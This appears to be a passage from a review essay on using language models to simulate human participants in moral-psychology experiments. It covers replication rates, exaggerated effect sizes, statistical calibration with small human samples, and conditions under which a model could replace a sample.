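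Of the eight remaining studies, the model reproduced three of the original results, while Many Labs 2 had reproduced four with human participants. The sizes of the effects are more revealing than this count. Here are four of them, in standard deviations:

| Effect | People in Many Labs 2 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| A cheaper gift seems more generous if it is expensive for its kind | 0.78 | 9.25 |
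| People think others would handle a traffic ticket as they would | 0.95 | 1.27 |
| Calling people "consumers" lowers trust in them | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Coming to class unprepared seems to make being called on likelier | 0.18 | −2.49 |

Park and colleagues count the result about consumers as a failure because the model's effect narrowly missed statistical significance. They count the result about gifts as a success, although the model's effect was 12 times the human effect. A replication rate can therefore be a poor summary of how closely a simulation matches people.

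One of the six unusable studies compared the moral values of liberals and conservatives. The model's answers identified it as conservative in 99.6 percent of runs, but as liberal in 99.3 percent when Park and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options. Its answers about moral values leaned right in both cases. Either version would have left almost no responses from one of the two groups being compared.

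In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight studies with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70b. GPT-4 came closest to people overall, but the models' agreement with people varied from study to study. One of the studies concerns a company chairman who approves a profitable programme without caring about its side effect on the environment. When the programme harms the environment, 82 percent of people say he harmed it intentionally, but when it helps, only 23 percent say he helped it intentionally. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro reproduced the direction of this effect, but they called the harm intentional and the help unintentional in every valid answer, a difference of 100 percentage points compared with 59 among people.

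The models also gave less varied answers in most studies, which inflates effects in another way. Psychologists usually report an effect as

d = (difference between the condition means) / (standard deviation within conditions)

so a smaller standard deviation makes the same difference look larger. In a study of when deception is permissible, GPT-4's mean judgements correlated .96 with people's across nine cases. The standard deviation within each case averaged 0.16 for GPT-4 and 0.53 for people. Even if GPT-4 had reproduced every difference between cases exactly, d would have been about three times too large (own arithmetic).

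Dillion and colleagues suggest that researchers could use a model to check whether a set of questions forms a reliable scale. Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024), in *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, tested this by having GPT-3.5 answer a new questionnaire about six moral values 1,000 times. The variance in its answers was 43 to 121 times smaller than in the answers of people from 19 populations. The values were also correlated differently in the model's answers than in people's. A researcher who used GPT-3.5 to pilot this questionnaire could have dropped good questions or kept bad ones. Abdurahman and colleagues acknowledge that asking one model the same questions repeatedly is a poor way to simulate the variety of a population.

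### Larger and more recent tests

The strongest evidence for simulation comes from predicting experimental effects. In July 2026, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues published *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* in *Nature*. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. They had GPT-4 simulate how such samples would respond in each condition, then calculated the differences between conditions. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, and GPT-4 was about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The correlation was also high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorisation can't fully explain it.

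The *Nature* abstract doesn't give the correlation, but *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper on the project by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported .85 over 476 effects. This is much better evidence for simulation than a correlation of .95 across scenarios, because a model that ignored the manipulations would predict no effects and so could not achieve such a correlation.

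Correlations across effects still ignore level and scale, as correlations across scenarios do. According to Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology, GPT-4's predicted effects in the *Nature* study were around twice as large as the real ones. Suppose the real effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the predictions correlate .85 with them but vary twice as widely. The average squared error of the predictions is then

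1 + 2² − 2 · .85 · 2 = 1.6

A trivial baseline that predicts no effect for every treatment would have an error of 1, which is lower than the model's. Halving every prediction would reduce the model's error to 0.3 (own arithmetic). A researcher could therefore use the raw predictions to choose the most promising of several treatments, but would need human results to know how much to shrink the predictions. Human forecasters overestimated the effects too, according to *Der berechenbare Mensch*, a 2026 article in the German newspaper taz.

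The correlations were lower in a second collection of 15 megastudies, which are large studies that compare many treatments at once. GPT-4 still did about as well as pooled experts, and its predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone. This supports using models to plan experiments, which Ashokkumar and colleagues also emphasise.

Counts of replicated findings are harder to interpret. Cui and colleagues simulated 156 published experiments in psychology and management. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that the simulations reproduced 73 to 81 percent of main effects but only 46 to 63 percent of interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Many theories in moral psychology predict interactions, for example that intention matters more for some wrongs than for others.

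A rate of 81 percent should be compared with how often the models find an effect where people showed none, because a simulation that always found a significant effect in the expected direction would score 100 percent on experiments that had found one. Hullman and colleagues report that the models produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant among people. If one model had both rates, it would be about equally likely to produce a significant result whether or not people had shown the effect, so a researcher could learn almost nothing from that result about which was the case. The two figures are the highest in their ranges and may come from different models, so the models may distinguish the two cases better than this comparison suggests.

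Some of the original studies that found no effect may also have missed a real one because their samples were small. Cui and colleagues account for noise in the human results by comparing the correlation between simulated and human effects, roughly .5, with the correlations between earlier human experiments and their replications. This is the right comparison because noise in human effects limits a correlation just as noise in ratings does. If true effects have a standard deviation of 0.15 across experiments and each estimate has a standard error of 0.15, the noise ceiling is only .71 (own arithmetic).

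Larger models and further training seem to help. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) covers nine experiments from operations management. The open model Qwen 2.5 reproduced seven of them in its 72-billion-parameter version but only three in its 7-billion-parameter version. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments. The training brought the best model's predictions 36 percent closer to the human distributions for studies the models had not seen. Such gains could occur in simulations of political opinions or prices but not of moral dilemmas, so moral psychologists would need to test such a model on their own experiments.

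Most of this evidence comes from GPT-4 or models of similar age or ability, which are now several generations old. Few studies seem to have replicated whole moral-psychology experiments with the leading models of 2026. Newer models did little to improve the digital twins of Peng and colleagues, but those twins had to predict differences between people. Predicting an average effect is a different task, and current models may do it much better than GPT-4 did.

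### Objections and replies

Harding and colleagues imagine that a model gives a surprising answer about a scenario for which no human data exist. The answer could reveal something new about people, or the model could have reacted to something in the prompt that people would ignore. Researchers can find out only by asking people. Schröder and colleagues argue more generally that if settling such doubts always requires a human study, researchers could use the human data and skip the simulation.

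Defenders can reply that checking a method occasionally is better than never using it. Laboratories trust a cheap instrument after comparing it with an accurate one on some samples, without repeating the comparison for every measurement. This reply works only if the new case resembles the ones in the comparison, and most of what a model gets right is unsurprising. A model would need a record of correctly predicting surprising results before it deserved trust about a new one. Researchers could use the *Nature* archive to test this by comparing the model with people on the experiments where human forecasters were most wrong.

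Moral opinions also change. Harding and colleagues give the example of American attitudes towards LGBT issues in the 2000s, which a model trained on older text would have misrepresented. Regular checks would detect such a change only after it had begun, and they would need human participants. An effect can be more stable than the opinions themselves. For example, an excuse might soften people's judgement of an act by the same amount before and after the act becomes more acceptable.

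Schröder and colleagues argue that language models can be expected to generalise to text that resembles their training data, but not to new situations with a similar meaning. Simulating a new experiment requires the second kind of generalisation, because otherwise there would be little reason to run the study. Their reworded scenarios illustrated the problem for the models they tested. However, GPT-4's success on unpublished experiments conflicts with the argument as a claim about all language models. Those experiments may have resembled published ones in form, so the result supports relying on a model for another survey experiment of a familiar type more than for a new kind of experiment.

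They also cite a proof by van Rooij and colleagues that it is computationally infeasible to find, from observations alone, a model that responds as people do to every possible input. A defender of simulation can accept this proof. It implies that a model will be wrong on some inputs, but a study uses only a few, and the model may be right on those.

CENTAUR was trained on about ten million human responses. Its developers say it can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be written in natural language, and they tested it on participants and experiments left out of its training. According to Schröder and colleagues, Bowers and colleagues doubt that CENTAUR will contribute to a theory of the mind because it had not faced difficult tests, it lacks the limits of human cognition and so can behave implausibly, and nobody knows how to extract a psychological theory from it.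 Its poor results on the reworded scenarios support the criticism of its testing. The difficulty of extracting a theory is a weaker objection to replacing participants, because researchers also have to experiment on people to develop a theory. But if the model lacks human limits, experiments on it could lead to a theory of the model rather than of people.

In 2023, Molly Crockett and Lisa Messeri objected to replacing human participants with language models. They worry more broadly that AI tools create "illusions of understanding", in which researchers mistake a fluent answer or a good prediction for an explanation. In later work, they argue that the history of the tools limits what simulations can show about people in general, partly because the training data don't represent humanity. Defenders can point out that psychology has long relied on American students and online volunteers. Abdurahman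 and colleagues answer that the discipline is trying to drop this habit and that simulation would be a step backwards, because models agree less with people in samples that are less Western, educated and rich.

The objection about understanding applies however accurate a model is. If simulation is cheap and human research expensive, researchers may drift towards questions that models answer well, such as ratings of short texts, and neglect how people behave. The taz article quotes Josef Brüderl of LMU Munich on a related concern, that simulated results could enter the training data of later models, which would then produce further results. A single study comparing a model with people would not reveal either problem.

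### Combining a small human sample with many model answers

Researchers can also use a model to stretch a human sample. They collect answers from n people, have the model predict those same people's answers, and have it predict the answers of a much larger number, N, who never take part. The estimate of the average answer is

(average prediction for the N) + (average of answer − prediction for the n)

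The second term measures the model's bias on real people and removes it. Hullman and colleagues call such methods *statistical calibration*. They also work for experimental effects. In an invented example, 10,000 simulated participants show an effect of 0.80. A real experiment with 200 people finds an effect of 0.35, while the model predicts 0.75 for the same 200. The calibrated estimate is 0.80 + (0.35 − 0.75), or 0.40. The correction removes most of the model's exaggeration, and the researchers don't need to know what caused it.

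How much the model adds depends on ρ, the correlation between its predictions and people's answers. If researchers give the predictions the best possible weight and have practically unlimited simulated answers, the variance of the estimate shrinks to

1 − ρ²

times its value with the human answers alone. In an experiment, ρ is the correlation *across people* within a condition. For the digital twins of Peng and colleagues it was typically about .20, which would make 100 participants worth 104. For their best outcomes, with a ρ of about .56, 100 participants would be worth about 146 (own arithmetic).

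The correlation across scenarios matters for another kind of question, such as how immoral the acts in 10,000 news stories are on average. If people rate a random 100 of those acts, the uncertainty comes mainly from which acts were sampled. A model whose ratings correlate .95 with the human means would make the 100 rated acts about as informative as 1,000 (own arithmetic). The same model could be almost useless to a researcher who is testing a manipulation.

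Poor predictions can even reduce precision if researchers give them full weight. With a ρ of .20 and predictions that vary as much as people's answers, 100 participants would give only as much precision as about 62 would without the predictions (own arithmetic). In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out when several methods of this kind improve precision. They also provide software that helps researchers choose a method and divide a budget between recruiting people and generating predictions.

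Calibration partly answers the objection by Harding and colleagues, since the human data needed for validation also improve the final estimate. But it still requires participants from the population being studied. It therefore can't fulfil one of the more ambitious hopes for simulation, which is to study people nobody can recruit, such as those who lived in the past.

### What would justify replacing the sample in a given study

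Hullman and colleagues, drawing on work by Ludwig and colleagues, give two conditions for substituting a model's answers for human ones without correction. The model must not have trained on any of the scenarios to which researchers want to generalise, and its errors must not change the quantity they are estimating. Few developers of leading models publish enough about their training data to show that the first condition holds. Showing directly that the second holds would require the human results that the model is supposed to replace.

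A more practical route is to define a family of experiments in advance and test the model on a random part of it. Manning and Horton did this with economic games, as Hullman and colleagues describe. A moral psychologist could combine 40 wrongful acts with ten excuses to get 400 small experiments, each comparing judgements of an act with and without the excuse. Human participants would complete 80 of these, chosen at random. The researcher could use half of the 80 to choose a prompt and the other half to measure the model's error. Because the choice was random, the measured error is a fair estimate of the model's error on the 320 experiments that no person has completed, even if the model has memorised some of the scenarios.

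The error to measure is the difference between the predicted and the true *effects*. Call its typical size τ. More simulated participants won't reduce it, because they all come from the same model. A human experiment with n people per condition has a standard error of s√(2/n), where s is the standard deviation of people's answers. The model is therefore as accurate as an experiment with

n = 2s² / τ²

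people per condition. If s is 1.6, as for the 30 moral scenarios, a τ of 0.5 makes the model worth about 20 people per condition, and a τ of 0.2 makes it worth 128. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 at the usual significance level, a researcher would need a τ of about 0.11, which corresponds to roughly 450 people per condition (own arithmetic, for one rating per person). A simulation of 10,000 participants would report a far smaller standard error than this, but that figure reflects only the randomness of the model's answers.

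Sampling error in the human effects makes τ look too large, so the researcher should subtract that error, as in the calculation of a noise ceiling. The test should also include manipulations that don't affect people, to show how often the model produces an effect where people show none, and should compare the model's error with the error from always predicting no effect. If the planned study is about differences between groups, the test has to cover those differences too. Bickley notes that companies can change or retire their models without notice, and the measured error applies only to the version tested.

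Replacing human participants with a model is most defensible for a large set of similar experiments, where people can complete a random subset and the model can complete the rest. A researcher running the first experiment of its kind has no such set from which to estimate τ, and so needs human participants.
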